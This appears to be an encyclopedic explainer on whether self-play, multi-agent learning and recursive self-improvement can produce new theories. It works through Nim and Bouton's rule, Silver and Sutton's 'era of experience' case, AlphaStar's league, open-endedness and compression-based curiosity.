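# Can self-play, multi-agent learning and self-improving AI produce useful new theories?

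## What a new theory is, and how self-play, multi-agent learning and self-improvement work

Self-play, multi-agent learning and recursive self-improvement are ways of building AI systems that supply much of their own training. A program may play thousands of games against a copy of itself, learn among other programs that are also learning, or rewrite parts of its own code. Self-play programs for Go, chess and poker have developed strategies that surpass human expertise, according to *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024). Some researchers expect such methods to eventually produce scientific and mathematical theories that nobody has thought of. Others think the systems can only search within the concepts, rules and tests that people gave them.

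The two camps also disagree about what would settle the matter. RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years Whether Large Language Models Can Make New Scientific Discoveries* (2025), a commentary from the American research organisation, predicted a long dispute because the words "useful" and "novel" are fuzzy. Almost anyone can reach a correct new finding by chaining together a few known facts. An interesting finding is much harder, and researchers judge interest partly by beauty and fashion. The commentary also distinguished AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, from an idea like Darwin's natural selection, which a person can grasp from an explanation in words and then take further.

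### Solutions, laws and frameworks

A finer sorting comes from Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?*, who divide discoveries in physics into new solutions, new laws and new frameworks. Some of their examples:

| Kind of discovery | What is new | Human examples | AI examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solution | a prediction, device or application | antennas; transistors | predicting how proteins fold; forecasting the weather |
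| Law | an equation, formula or explicit theory | Kepler's laws of planetary motion; the Lorentz force on a moving charge | a formula for the concentration of dark matter; formulas for scattering amplitudes, which describe particle collisions |
| Framework | a mathematical language or symmetry principle | calculus; field theory with vector calculus | ? |

They entered the question mark themselves. They credit AI with real creativity, citing an OpenAI model's 2026 disproof of a famous conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points in the plane, but write that no AI has yet made a discovery of the framework kind.

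Here, a theory is a set of concepts and principles that explains many cases and that people or programs can reuse on new ones. A single protein structure or proof is not a theory, even if it was hard to get. A formula that fits one body of data may or may not be part of a theory. Frameworks are the most far-reaching theories because they supply the language people use to state laws.

The categories are not sharply separated, as Shalyt and colleagues admit. General relativity is a framework, and the Schwarzschild metric, which describes spacetime around a single round mass, is technically just one solution of its equations. Yet that solution revealed black holes and changed how physicists understood the framework. The categories also apply outside physics. Over the centuries mathematicians found many separate formulas for π and *e*, then recognised many of them as cases of the theory of continued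 fractions. Recently researchers unified them in a framework of "conservative matrix fields", which they found with the help of algorithms.

### Skill and theory in the game of Nim

The game of Nim can illustrate the difference between a skill and a theory, and it is small enough to work through by hand. Two players start with some piles of counters and take turns removing one or more counters from a single pile. Whoever takes the last counter wins.

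Suppose the piles hold 3, 4 and 5. A program could learn to play this game perfectly without a theory. The game has 4 × 5 × 6 = 120 possible positions, including the one where every pile is empty, and the program could store a table with a winning move for each position, or a mark that none exists. The entry for the opening position would be to reduce the pile of 3 to 1. The table would contain no reason for the move and no entry for piles of 9, 5 and 12.

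In *Nim, A Game with a Complete Mathematical Theory* (1901), Charles Bouton found a rule that covers every position in the game. A player writes the size of each pile in binary, one number under another, and adds the columns without carrying, putting 0 under a column with an even number of ones and 1 under a column with an odd number. If the result is zero, the position is a "safe combination", and the player who leaves it for the opponent can always win.

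| Pile | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Sum without carrying | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The bottom row is binary for 2, so the position is not safe and the player to move can win. To bring the sum to zero, that player has to flip only the twos digit of one pile. Flipping it in the pile of 3 changes 011 to 001, or 1. Flipping it in the pile of 4 or 5 would raise that pile to 6 or 7, and players can't add counters. The only winning move is therefore to take two counters from the pile of 3, which leaves 1, 4 and 5, a combination on Bouton's list of safe positions.

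Bouton also proved that this works. Any move from a safe combination spoils it, because the move changes one pile and the other two allow only one safe size for it. The player can then always restore a safe combination. When a binary number gets smaller, the leftmost digit to change goes from 1 to 0, which leaves an odd number of 1s in that column. Exactly one of the untouched piles has a 1 there. The player changes that 1 to a 0 and sets the digits to its right so that every column is even again. If the opponent answers 1, 4, 5 by cutting the 5 to 3, the player cuts the 4 to 2 and leaves 1, 2, 3. The counters must run out, and the player who keeps leaving safe combinations takes the last one.

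The same few lines show that 9, 5 and 12 is a safe position, so the player to move should lose, and Bouton extended them to any number of piles. They also apply to games with other rules. Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, set out the Sprague–Grundy theorem, which covers every finite game in which both players have the same moves available and the last to move wins. Each position in such a game behaves like a single Nim pile. The size of that pile, called the position's value, is the smallest whole number, counting from 0, that is not the value of any position one move away. For example, if a player may remove only one or two counters from a pile, an empty pile has value 0, one counter has value 1, two have value 2, three have value 0 again, and the pattern repeats. Piles of 4 and 5 then have values 1 and 2, and Bouton's sum is not zero. Taking one counter from the 5 makes both values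 1, and wins. A table of Nim positions would be no help in this game, and a self-play program in the style of DeepMind's AlphaZero struggled even with Nim once Zhou and Riis enlarged the board.

A rule can exist before its theory is complete. According to a footnote in Bouton's paper, Paul E. More had described an equivalent method in October 1899 for the version of Nim in which the player who takes the last counter loses, but he could not prove it. More's rule already did far more than a table could. Bouton's proof showed why the rule works, which makes it much easier to see which other games it applies to.

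In *The Second Machine Turn* (2025), the mathematician Asvin G. makes a general case for explicit concepts of this sort. A twenty-step proof with a hundred options at each step has 100²⁰ possible paths, far too many to try, and concepts shorten the search. Finding the area under a curve from first principles means taking the limit of an endless sum, but someone who has the concept of an antiderivative can evaluate it at two points and subtract. People can also pass on a concept that has a name and a definition, and repair one part of an argument without rebuilding the rest. Asvin G. thinks chess and Go players can leave their ideas implicit in their play because the rules never change, whereas mathematicians keep needing new vocabulary. The essay offers an argument, not an experimental result, but it gives a reason to be cautious about treating success at games as a step towards theories.

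### What "useful" can mean

A theory can be useful because it predicts correctly, helps solve problems other than the one it was made for, or gives people something they can understand and build on. Bouton's theory is useful in all three ways, but often a theory is useful in only some of them. Shalyt and colleagues point out that Euclid, Ptolemy and Ibn al-Haytham described the bending of light with good numerical success, although they started from wrong ideas about vision. DeepMind's weather model GraphCast forecasts from patterns in data, without explicit laws of fluid motion.

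Shalyt and colleagues suggest that AI systems may develop mathematics that they can pass to one another but cannot explain to people. Such a theory might predict well and solve many problems, but it would fail the test in RAND's commentary, which is that a conceptual discovery makes a human say "I get it now" and have further ideas. If a theory only has to predict, it is fair to say that AI met the standard years ago.

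### How the systems learn

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The learner, or agent, observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Training then adjusts the agent's policy, its way of choosing actions, so that actions leading to higher reward become more likely. The agent maximises the expected value of $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. For example, a Nim program could begin with random moves against a fixed opponent and receive 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. It isn't told which moves were good, but over many games it learns to choose the moves that tend to come before wins more often.

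In self-play, the opponent is a copy or an earlier version of the learner. The Nim program now plays both sides, so its opponent gets harder to beat as the program improves. But in rock-paper-scissors, a player who trains only to beat its latest self moves from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock without improving. Many methods therefore keep a population of past players. In the general scheme that Zhang and colleagues describe, each round trains a new player against opponents drawn from the population, adds it to the population, measures how all the players perform and updates how opponents are drawn. With language models, self-play often takes a different form, in which one copy of the model sets problems and another tries to solve them.

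Multi-agent reinforcement learning puts several learning agents in one environment, where they may compete, cooperate or do both. For example, three robots might fetch goods in a warehouse where some crates are too heavy for one robot. Each robot learns from its own rewards, but the results of its actions depend on what the other two do, and their behavior changes as they learn. A route that worked yesterday may be blocked today because another robot has learned to use it. The number of possible joint actions also multiplies with each added robot. If each robot has six actions, the team has 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 joint actions at every step.

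In recursive self-improvement, an AI system improves the means used to improve itself or its successor. A simple case is a coding agent that rewrites the tools and instructions it uses for editing code, then uses the new ones to make the next round of changes. *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, uses the term only for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. Anthropic wrote that this had not happened yet and that people still chose which problems to work on.

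Self-play in a game is a special case of multi-agent reinforcement learning, which is a kind of reinforcement learning. Recursive self-improvement is a separate category that can overlap with all three. A Nim program that plays itself a million times becomes a better player, but its human-written training procedure stays the same. The process becomes recursive only when the system changes that procedure and the new procedure trains better than the old one.

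Researchers seldom test for that. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) examined 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursive self-improvement. Of these, 26 claimed a better improvement procedure, but only 4 of those started an earlier and a later procedure from identical systems, gave both the same budget and compared the results. Without such a comparison, a final system may score higher because the search ran longer, not because the procedure improved.

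The term "self-improvement" is looser and covers even more. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* and found the term applied both to a model that rereads its draft and fixes an error and to an agent that rewrites its own codebase. They counted 393 papers on systems that improve while in use, 340 on training from self-generated material, 318 on improving the judge of the system's work, 139 on automating AI research, and 60 on theory, limits and safety. The counts are approximate because keyword rules and a single annotator sorted the papers. Nearly all the papers study systems that improve against a fixed outside standard, which the survey calls bounded self-refinement, and very few study systems that also revise the standard.

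### The verifier

All of these loops contain a verifier, the part that judges each attempt automatically. In Nim it is the rule about the last counter. For a coding agent it may be a set of tests, and for a mathematical system it may be a proof checker such as Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The survey by Chen and colleagues ranks verifiers from most to least reliable: proof checkers, program tests (which a faulty program can pass), other AI models acting as judges, and a model's confidence in its own answer. Self-improvement has been strongest where the verifier is most reliable, though the survey presents this as an observation and not a measured law.

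One experiment in the survey shows how much the outside check matters. Models from three companies criticised and revised their own work for ten rounds. With no outside check, the amount of new information in each revision fell by 55 per cent, and the models mostly reworded what they had already written. When the researchers added a single verification step in the third round, the amount of new information rose again.

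A verifier can only check attempts at a target that someone has already chosen, usually a win, a passed test or a finished proof. If every game of Nim starts from piles of 3, 4 and 5, a program with a 120-entry lookup table gets the same reward as a program with Bouton's rule. The rule gets more reward only when there are too many starting positions for any table to hold. Even then, the program is rewarded for winning moves, whether or not anyone could write down the rule that produces them.

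## The case for learning from experience alone

David Silver and Richard Sutton expect that rewards which depend on results, like a win at Nim, will take AI beyond what people know. Silver led the work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero at DeepMind. Sutton is a founder of reinforcement learning and a winner of the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, set out their joint case, which comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

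1. Human data records what people already know or believe, mistakes included.
2. A system that only imitates this data, or that human judges reward for what looks good to them, inherits the mistakes and earns nothing for a good idea that the judges fail to recognise.
3. A system that acts and observes the results can find out that a belief is false, and can learn things that nobody has written down.
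4. Human knowledge therefore puts no ceiling on what such a system can learn.

Suppose a program learns Nim by copying games from a town where players always take counters from the largest pile. With piles of 3, 4 and 5, it will take from the 5 and lose to a perfect opponent. The winning move, taking two counters from the pile of 3, appears nowhere in the town's records, and the town's best player would give it a low grade. A self-play program will sooner or later try that move and learn from the final result that it works. Kahn (2026), in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*, made a similar point about move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Expert commentators thought the move was a mistake, so human graders might have trained the program not to play it.

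Silver and Sutton call a reward "grounded" when it measures the consequences of an action. People can supply grounded rewards, for example by eating a cake and reporting that it tastes good. An expert who scores the recipe before anyone bakes it is only guessing at the result, so that score isn't grounded. Silver and Sutton also expect useful human data to run out, because developers have already used, or soon will use, most of the text that could improve a strong model. Experience keeps supplying new data because an agent gets into new situations as it becomes stronger.

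Silver and Sutton's example from the history of science is the part of their case that bears most directly on theories. An AI system trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events in terms of spirits. Trained on texts from 1,000 years ago, it might have appealed to God, and on texts from 300 years ago, to Newton's mechanics. People moved beyond each way of thinking by making hypotheses, running experiments and revising their principles. An agent that doesn't test its ideas against the world, they write, will become "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

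An agent that learns from experience can still start with human knowledge. Silver and Sutton describe agents that learn "predominantly" from experience and test the assumptions they inherit. Their main example from mathematics, DeepMind's theorem-proving program AlphaProof, started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs written by people and then generated a hundred million more. Silver's new company has since taken the stricter position that an agent should use no human data.

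### Sutton's three steps of discovery

In May 2026, Sutton described more generally what imitation lacks in *AI Creativity and Discovery*, a recorded talk for a workshop on AI and science. He began with an old joke in which a reviewer calls a researcher's work novel and good, then adds that the good parts are not novel and the novel parts are not good. Sutton thinks this is true of generative AI that learns only by supervised learning, which means learning to reproduce examples. Such a model's output is good where it follows the training data, because the people who produced the data did good work. The model also makes its choices partly at random, which can produce novel output that departs from the data, but nothing makes that output good. People call it a hallucination when it appears in a factual answer.

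Discovery, in Sutton's account, takes three steps:

- **Variation.** The system produces different possibilities. A good scientist doesn't choose theories at random, so variation is partly informed, but it must also be partly blind, because there is nothing to discover if the answer is already certain.
- **Evaluation.** Something shows which possibilities work.
- **Selective retention.** The system keeps the best ones and builds on them.

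Sutton credits these three steps to earlier writers, including Donald Campbell and Daniel Dennett, and finds them in natural selection, the scientific method and everyday learning. He goes further by applying them to modern AI. A purely supervised model produces variation, but once trained it cannot evaluate what it generates, so it cannot keep the best. If a person asks for ten pictures and picks one, the person supplies the evaluation, and the person and the model together have discovered a good picture. Sutton says a fully autonomous system needs an explicit goal it can access to evaluate what it generates, such as checkmate or a finished proof.

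He also named AI systems that he thinks have found things both novel and good: AlphaGo, AlphaZero, AlphaProof, the protein program AlphaFold, the simulated-racing program GT Sophy, Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code, and a reinforcement-learning system that assigns cars to ride-sharing passengers.

### Oak, a design for building concepts

The three steps could apply to a single move as easily as to a concept. Sutton proposed an architecture for learning concepts in a 2025 keynote talk. He calls it Oak, short for "options and knowledge". An Oak agent starts without specialist knowledge of its world. It picks out a feature of its experience that seems useful and sets itself the subtask of bringing that feature about. It then learns a way of acting that achieves the subtask, which reinforcement-learning researchers call an option. It also learns to predict what follows when it uses the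 option, and it plans with these predictions. It builds more abstract features from the ones that prove useful.

For example, a delivery robot might identify "being in a doorway" as a feature and learn to get to doorways. It could then plan a trip as a series of rooms rather than thousands of small movements, and later form the concept of a floor or a building. An Oak agent that played Nim might, in principle, construct the feature "every binary column has an even number of ones" and aim for positions that have it. The agent would then have the core of Bouton's rule but not his proof of it.

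Oak is still a plan. The blogger galtay, who summarised the keynote, had the impression that Sutton was excited about ideas he had not fully worked out, and recorded that Sutton named inadequate learning algorithms as the biggest bottleneck. The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* identifies the missing piece as reliable continual learning, the ability to keep learning for a whole lifetime. Neural networks tend to fail at this because new training can overwrite old knowledge, and because a network that has trained for a long time can lose its ability to learn anything new.

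Sutton explains the loss of learning ability by the same three steps. Deep learning gets its variation only once, from the small random numbers that a network starts with. His research group's algorithm, continual backpropagation, keeps variation going by occasionally resetting a little-used neuron to small random values. Sutton also considers forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind this algorithm, according to Sequoia's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. Even if he is right, a network that keeps learning and forgets nothing would be only a precondition for Oak. Only a working agent could show whether the cycle of features and subtasks builds up to a scientific concept.

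### Ineffable Intelligence

Silver left DeepMind in January 2026 to run Ineffable Intelligence, a company in London. A person familiar with Silver's thinking described the aim to Kahn as "an endlessly learning superintelligence that self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge". In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, an announcement by the venture capital firm Sequoia, Huang and Lin wrote that the system will have no pre-training and no human data. They invite readers to imagine a machine that derives the laws of physics from first principles and invents new branches of mathematics. These would be frameworks, but Sequoia co-led the company's first funding round and has a financial interest in its success.

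The agent would learn "in a world built to teach it", but Huang and Lin don't explain what that world would contain. If it is a simulator, its designers will have programmed the physics. The agent could rediscover the laws they programmed, or work out consequences they had not foreseen, but it could not test those laws against nature and correct them.

The company has disclosed far more about its resources than about its methods. Kahn (2026) reported in September, in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*, that it had raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion. Three of the six new cofounders had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for playing StarCraft II. In June the company chose Google Cloud to supply its computing, with Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AlphaGo's David Silver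 puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*. By early December 2026 Ineffable had published no system or experimental result, so it is not yet evidence for either side.

### Whether language models are an exception

Much of the criticism concerns the contrast with language models. The Context's *Sutton Says Supervised Generative AI Can't Discover. Half of That Holds* (2026) agrees that a generator cannot discover anything without evaluation, but argues that Sutton's own examples contradict his verdict on language models. Claude Code, for instance, is built around a language model. It writes a program, runs it, checks which tests fail and tries again, a process that involves variation, evaluation and retention.

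Sutton allowed for this in part, saying in the talk that some language models have additions that make them more than generative AI, and that his criticism applies only as far as a model relies on supervised learning. That exception covers most of the field, because developers now routinely give their leading models reinforcement learning after pre-training, often with rewards for correct answers or working code, and connect them to tools that check their output. Silver and Sutton cited the Chinese company DeepSeek's use of reinforcement learning as a sign that the era of experience may already have started for language models. The three-step account is therefore a poor reason to expect that language models will never form theories. It is more useful for identifying which parts of a system make discoveries.

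AlphaFold poses a different problem for Sutton's claim that supervised learning never produces anything both novel and good. DeepMind trained it mainly on protein structures that experimenters had already determined, which is supervised learning, yet it has accurately predicted many structures that nobody had determined. Sutton divides a model's output into what comes from the data and what comes from chance, but a model can also learn a regularity from its data and apply it to a case the data does not contain. Sutton could reply that only an experiment shows which predictions are right. That is true, but it is a weaker claim than his original one.

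People also disagree about whether human data limits what an agent can learn or gives it a head start. The conclusion of *Welcome to the Era of Experience* depends on grounded rewards, but not on excluding human data. An agent that has read every physics textbook can still run an experiment and find the textbooks wrong. Kahn describes reinforcement-learning purists as believing that AI must discard human knowledge and learn from scratch. Go provides some support for this view. Huang and Lin point out that DeepMind's program became much stronger when it learned without human games.

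Go is an easy case for starting from nothing, though, because every game ends in a result. Even two programs that move at random will produce a winner, so there is a reward to learn from at the start. Rewards can be much rarer in mathematics. If only one path works in the earlier example of a twenty-step proof, a random attempt has a 1 in 10⁴⁰ chance of success, and all the failures may earn the same reward of zero. To get started, an agent would need easier problems to practise on, partial credit or some human proofs, which AlphaProof had.

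### From exceeding human knowledge to forming theories

Even if the argument succeeds and an agent learns things that no person knows, the agent still might not have a theory. The Nim program with a lookup table, for example, would beat every player in the town without any concept of a safe combination. In a November 2025 talk, *The Era of Experience*, Silver (2025) gave three examples of what experience can do: AlphaZero's victories at board games, AlphaProof's medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad and DiscoRL, a system that found better reinforcement-learning algorithms than people had designed. His list and Sutton's similar one consist of strategies, proofs, predictions and algorithms, which are closer to solutions than to frameworks.

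Silver and Sutton's paper mentions a possible answer, the "reward is enough" hypothesis, which they proposed with two colleagues in 2021. An agent that pursues even a simple goal in a complicated world may have to master many skills to reach it. Theory-making could be one of them, since no table can hold every situation in the real world. This is plausible, but a large neural network may get by with many overlapping patterns that no one would call a theory. People might also be unable to understand a theory that did emerge. Silver and Sutton expect agents to find more efficient ways of thinking than human language, and concede that this may make the agents harder to interpret.

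Silver and Sutton's own example from history also shows the gap. Moving from explanations based on spirits to Newton's physics required experiments, but people had watched things fall for thousands of years before anyone wrote down the laws of motion. Somebody also had to think of the hypothesis. They put "making hypotheses" first in their account of how people progressed, but their argument is mostly about what happens to a hypothesis afterwards.

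Even a good hypothesis may take a long time to lead to a reward. Copernicus's sun-centred astronomy did not at first predict the positions of the planets clearly better than Ptolemy's did, and the largest gains came when Kepler and Newton built on it over the next century and a half. An agent rewarded for accurate predictions would have had little reason to switch in 1543. Silver and Sutton want agents that pursue goals over many years and accept short-term losses, which requires a discount factor γ very close to 1 in the formula for expected reward. With γ = 0.99, a reward that arrives 1,000 steps later counts for about 0.00004 of an immediate one. Raising γ makes distant rewards matter, but the agent must then work out which of many thousands of earlier actions led to the reward. The agent also has to wait for results in the physical world. Silver and Sutton note that a new drug would still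 need real trials, which take time however clever the designer is.

### Where the rewards come from

Silver and Sutton argue that the world is full of signals an agent could use as rewards, such as costs, error rates, exam results, energy consumption and carbon dioxide levels. They suggest that a neural network could choose and combine these to suit a user's goal. If someone wants to get fitter, the reward might depend on heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The network would then correct its choice using the user's reports of satisfaction. In this way, a small amount of human feedback could direct a large amount of independent learning.

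The proposal suits goals whose success can be measured, such as finding a material with higher tensile strength. It is much less clear how to measure whether a definition is good or a conjecture is promising, and an agent that only cuts costs or raises exam scores has no particular reason to look for either. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier reinforcement-learning systems never moved from closed problems with one precise reward to open-ended problems with many seemingly ill-defined ones. They expect richer signals to make this possible, but in the systems they cite as successes, people had already turned the goal into something a computer could score.

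Sutton remarks in the talk that some theories explain the data better than others. For scientific laws, this suggests a possible goal for an agent that has data and a way to weigh accuracy against simplicity. According to Web Directions' *Richard Sutton*, a summary of a 2025 interview, he has also suggested that part of an agent's reward could be intrinsic, given for improving its understanding of its environment. But someone then has to define understanding in a form that a program can compute. Krenn and Champion write in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science* that researchers still need to translate understanding, curiosity, surprise and interest into computable objectives.

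People who are optimistic about automated discovery are troubled by the same difficulty. Air Street Press' *Beyond hill climbing* reports on a talk by Raileanu, who leads the open-endedness team at Google DeepMind. It argues that the central problem is measurement, because researchers can search well for anything they can measure but don't yet know how to measure what makes a discovery good. In Nim, a proof checker could confirm Bouton's theorem for every possible set of piles. It could also confirm that a player who faces a single pile can win by taking all of it, but an agent couldn't learn from the check which of the two results was worth finding.

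## The case for competing populations and self-improving systems

A Nim program that always starts from piles of 3, 4 and 5 stops improving once its 120-entry table is full, however long it plays. Some researchers conclude that a single learner with a fixed goal is not enough for open-ended discovery. One proposal is to surround the learner with other learners that keep changing the task, and another is to let the system improve how it learns.

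### Rivals as a source of new problems

Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*, imagine Go for one player, who places black stones on a 19 × 19 grid to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to place stones all along the edge, and once the player finds it, there is nothing left to learn. Adding a second player, who interferes by placing white stones, makes the game rich enough to have occupied people for thousands of years.

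An agent alone in its environment can only become as clever as that environment demands, so researchers have to keep designing harder ones. Leibo and colleagues call this the "problem problem". They think life on Earth solved it because each species is part of the others' environment. For example, early photosynthesising organisms produced most of the oxygen that many later organisms depended on.

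An autocurriculum is a sequence of challenges that learners create for one another by adapting. Reinforcement learning usually involves a trade-off between doing what already works and trying something new. When a rival adapts, the old behavior stops working, so an agent that follows its reward has to explore. OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment is a well-known demonstration of an autocurriculum.

Cooperation can have the same effect. Herders who share a pasture each gain by adding animals, until the grass is gone. They can agree to punish anyone who overgrazes, but then each herder would rather leave the punishing to others, so the group needs another rule. No herder can solve either problem alone.

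An autocurriculum might lead a Nim program to Bouton's rule. Suppose a second program, the setter, chooses the starting piles and earns a reward whenever the player turns a winning position into a losing one. The setter would soon choose piles outside the player's table of memorized positions. The player could extend the table, but the setter can always choose bigger piles, and eventually a general rule takes less memory than a longer table. Once the player has the rule, the setter can't find any more positions that the player gets wrong. The player still has no proof that the rule always works, and neither program is rewarded for studying games with other rules.

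### Going in circles

Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that an autocurriculum may repeat itself, as self-play does when it cycles through rock, paper and scissors. Each new player beats the one before, so every round of training looks like progress, but the fourth player is the same as the first.

Fictitious self-play avoids this by training each new player against all the earlier ones. After one rock, the best reply is paper. Against one rock and one paper, paper is still best, because it beats one and draws with the other. Against one rock and two papers, paper and scissors do equally well. If ties go to the move that the latest player did not choose, the next player chooses scissors, and the totals grow as follows:

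| Players so far | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 12 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| 30 | 10 | 11 | 9 |
| 300 | 100 | 101 | 99 |

The newest player still makes a single predictable move, which is easy to beat, but the mixture of all the players approaches one third for each move. No opponent can beat an exactly even mixture on average. When both sides play it, they are at a Nash equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing strategy alone.

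Most games combine cycles of this kind with real differences in skill. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) describes a game as an upright spinning top, where height represents skill and the width at each height represents the number of cycles among players of about that skill. Where the top is wide, a learner needs a population of different opponents to keep improving. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) reports experiments on Blotto games, in which players divide limited resources and cycles are common. Methods that kept a population did far better than plain self-play.

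Leibo and colleagues suggest that people escape such cycles because human cultures have exceptionally long memories. Other animals also have autocurricula, but their innovations don't accumulate as human ones do. An archive of past programs gives AI systems a kind of memory, but it stores the programs and not the reasons they won, which a theory can record.

### AlphaStar's league

DeepMind used a population of agents on a large scale for StarCraft II, a war game in which players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time while seeing only part of the map. Some types of unit beat others in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) reports that even fictitious self-play did not produce strong agents. The developers took an idea from human practice, where a friend may help a player improve by attacking that player's weak points rather than trying to become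 the best player overall.

The resulting league had three kinds of learner, as Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, describe:

- Three main agents, one for each of the game's races, learned to beat everyone. They practised most against the past players that beat them most often.
- Three main exploiters played only against the current main agents and looked for their weaknesses.
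- Six league exploiters played against all past players and looked for weaknesses that the whole league shared.

Over 44 days the league accumulated almost 900 players, and the final agents ranked above 99.8 per cent of ranked human players. Smaller experiments tested the population's contribution using Elo ratings, where a higher rating means a stronger player. The main agents alone reached 1,540. Adding main exploiters raised this to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. Agents trained by plain self-play reached 1,519 but forgot more about how to beat their past versions. Their worst win rate against those versions averaged 46 per cent, compared with 71 per cent for agents whose training mixed self-play with past opponents.

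The league is weaker evidence that rivals can replace human ideas. In the same experiments, an agent trained without human games reached a rating of 149, below the 418 of the game's built-in "very easy" opponent. Vinyals and colleagues explain why new strategies are hard to find. An agent that has learned to fight with ground units gets worse when it first tries aircraft, and it is very unlikely to discover by chance the long sequence of actions needed to use aircraft well. The experiments used one map and limited training, so a longer run might have done better. Still, competition rewarded new strategies but did not make them easy to find, and AlphaStar got its first strategies from people.

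### Open-endedness and stepping stones

Researchers who want discovery to continue without limit call the property they are looking for open-endedness. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define a system as open-ended for a particular observer if the things it produces are both novel and learnable. The observer sees the first $t$ things and tries to predict a later one, number $T$. Let $\ell(t,T)$ be the expected error. The definition then has two conditions:

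- **Novelty.** For every $t$ and every later $T$, there is a still later $T'$ with $\ell(t,T') > \ell(t,T)$. For an observer who stops learning, something harder to predict is always coming.
- **Learnability.** Whenever $t < t' < T$, $\ell(t',T) < \ell(t,T)$. Seeing more of the earlier things makes the later ones easier to predict.

A television showing random noise fails the first condition, because the observer soon learns all it can about the noise. If someone keeps switching to unrelated channels, the pictures stay novel, but earlier channels don't help the observer predict later ones, so the second condition fails.

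Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo as open-ended because it kept finding strategies that surprised experts and that experts could learn from. They add that this kind of self-play cannot by itself make scientific discoveries that combine insights from separate fields. In other systems, novelty levels off. AdA, a DeepMind agent that practised on 25 billion variants of tasks in a simulated world, began to level off after about a month of training. POET, a program that evolves obstacle courses together with the agents that cross them, must level off once its agents can cross every terrain it can generate.

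POET also illustrates a claim made by the researchers Kenneth Stanley, Jeff Clune and Tim Rocktäschel that people seldom reach great discoveries by aiming straight at them. The program sometimes moves an agent to a different course, and some agents eventually solve courses that direct training on the same course could not solve, because they learned a necessary skill elsewhere. Researchers call such intermediate results stepping stones. Similarly, Greek mathematicians studied ellipses some 1,800 years before Kepler used one to describe the orbit of Mars, and they were not trying to explain planetary motion. Kepler was, so the claim is more convincing for the steps that come long before a discovery than for the last one.

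A system should therefore keep an archive of interesting results, including those that score badly. Copernicus's astronomy would have deserved a place in it in 1543. But the system needs a way to recognise what is interesting, and the definition of open-endedness leaves this to the observer, who chooses which errors count. A program could invent games of removing counters, with ever stranger rules, and work out the winning positions in each. An observer might keep being surprised and keep learning without ever finding a use for the results. Hughes and colleagues recognise the danger that a system free to explore all of mathematics may end up producing "obscure theorems".

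### Curiosity as compression

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist who has worked on artificial curiosity since 1990, proposed a measure of interest that a program can compute. In the version that Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, sets out, an agent stores everything it has observed and keeps looking for shorter descriptions of it. Whenever it finds one, it earns a reward equal to the number of bits saved:

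$$r = L_{\text{old}} - L_{\text{new}}$$

Here $L_{\text{old}}$ and $L_{\text{new}}$ are the lengths of the old and new descriptions of the same data, including any rules needed to read them.

Suppose the agent has a record of which Nim positions are safe, for three piles of 0 to 15 counters each. There are 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 positions, so the record takes 4,096 bits at one bit per position. The agent then notices that for any two pile sizes, exactly one size of the third pile makes the position safe. It can now store that size in 4 bits for each of the 256 pairs, which takes 1,024 bits. With, say, 100 bits of instructions, the description shrinks to 1,124 bits, and the agent earns a reward of 2,972 for the bits saved. Later it finds Bouton's rule and earns another 924 by writing it as a program of perhaps 200 bits that generates the whole record.

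A reward for compression, unlike one for winning, favors the rule over the table. It also encourages the agent to move on once it has learned the rule. Bouton's rule already compresses the records of larger Nim piles, so the agent can get more reward only from data that the rule does not explain, such as records of a game with other rules. It gets no reward for watching a dark room, which is already fully predictable, or a screen of random noise, which never will be. Schmidhuber also expects concepts to emerge as a by-product, because giving something that recurs, such as daylight, a short internal code saves bits. In the same terms, Newton's law of gravity was a discovery because it shortened the description of many falling objects, and general relativity shortened it again by explaining deviations from Newton's predictions.

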